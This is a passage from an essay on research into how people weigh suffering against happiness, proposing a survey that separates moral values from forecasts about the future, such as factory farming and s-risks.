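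The mood questions in the first experiment by Caviola and colleagues can't settle this, because a person's happiness doesn't show what she expects for humanity. Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* reports no results, but it proposes a survey that could supply half of the answer, the moral weight a person gives to suffering. A few hundred effective altruists would respond to about thirty dilemmas that vary the kind, intensity and duration of happiness and suffering. The survey would rank respondents on each dilemma by how much happiness they required to outweigh the suffering. If those who ranked high on some dilemmas also ranked high on the others, it would make sense to speak of a person's general moral weight on suffering. If they didn't, the two-way test would need a separate weight for each kind of suffering.

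The other half is to measure forecasts. Simply asking people how much good and bad they expect would be a mistake, because their answers also depend on what they value. Althaus imagines a hedonist who expects a thousand times as much good as bad, and an AI that wants paperclips, hates spam emails and expects ten times as much bad as good. The two may agree about everything that will happen, including plenty of happiness and plenty of spam. People who think suffering matters more might likewise report worse futures just because they weigh the same events differently. A survey could then find a strong link between values and forecasts where none exists.

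A better study would ask participants to predict events that people can recognise whatever their values, such as how many animals will live on factory farms in five years, or how likely governments are to ban torture by digital means within fifty years. It would include Althaus's dilemmas and standard questionnaires for depression and optimism. Participants would divide $100 between preventing extinction and preventing s-risks, then divide it again after imagining either a happier future or equal weights, assigned at random. This would apply the two-way test to hundreds of people instead of a few authors. Following them for several years would help show whether depression came before or after their concern about suffering.

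The researchers could also check the five-year forecasts against what happened. If people who put a high moral weight on suffering had expected more animals on factory farms than everyone else did, and were right, their forecast would be hard to attribute to their mood.
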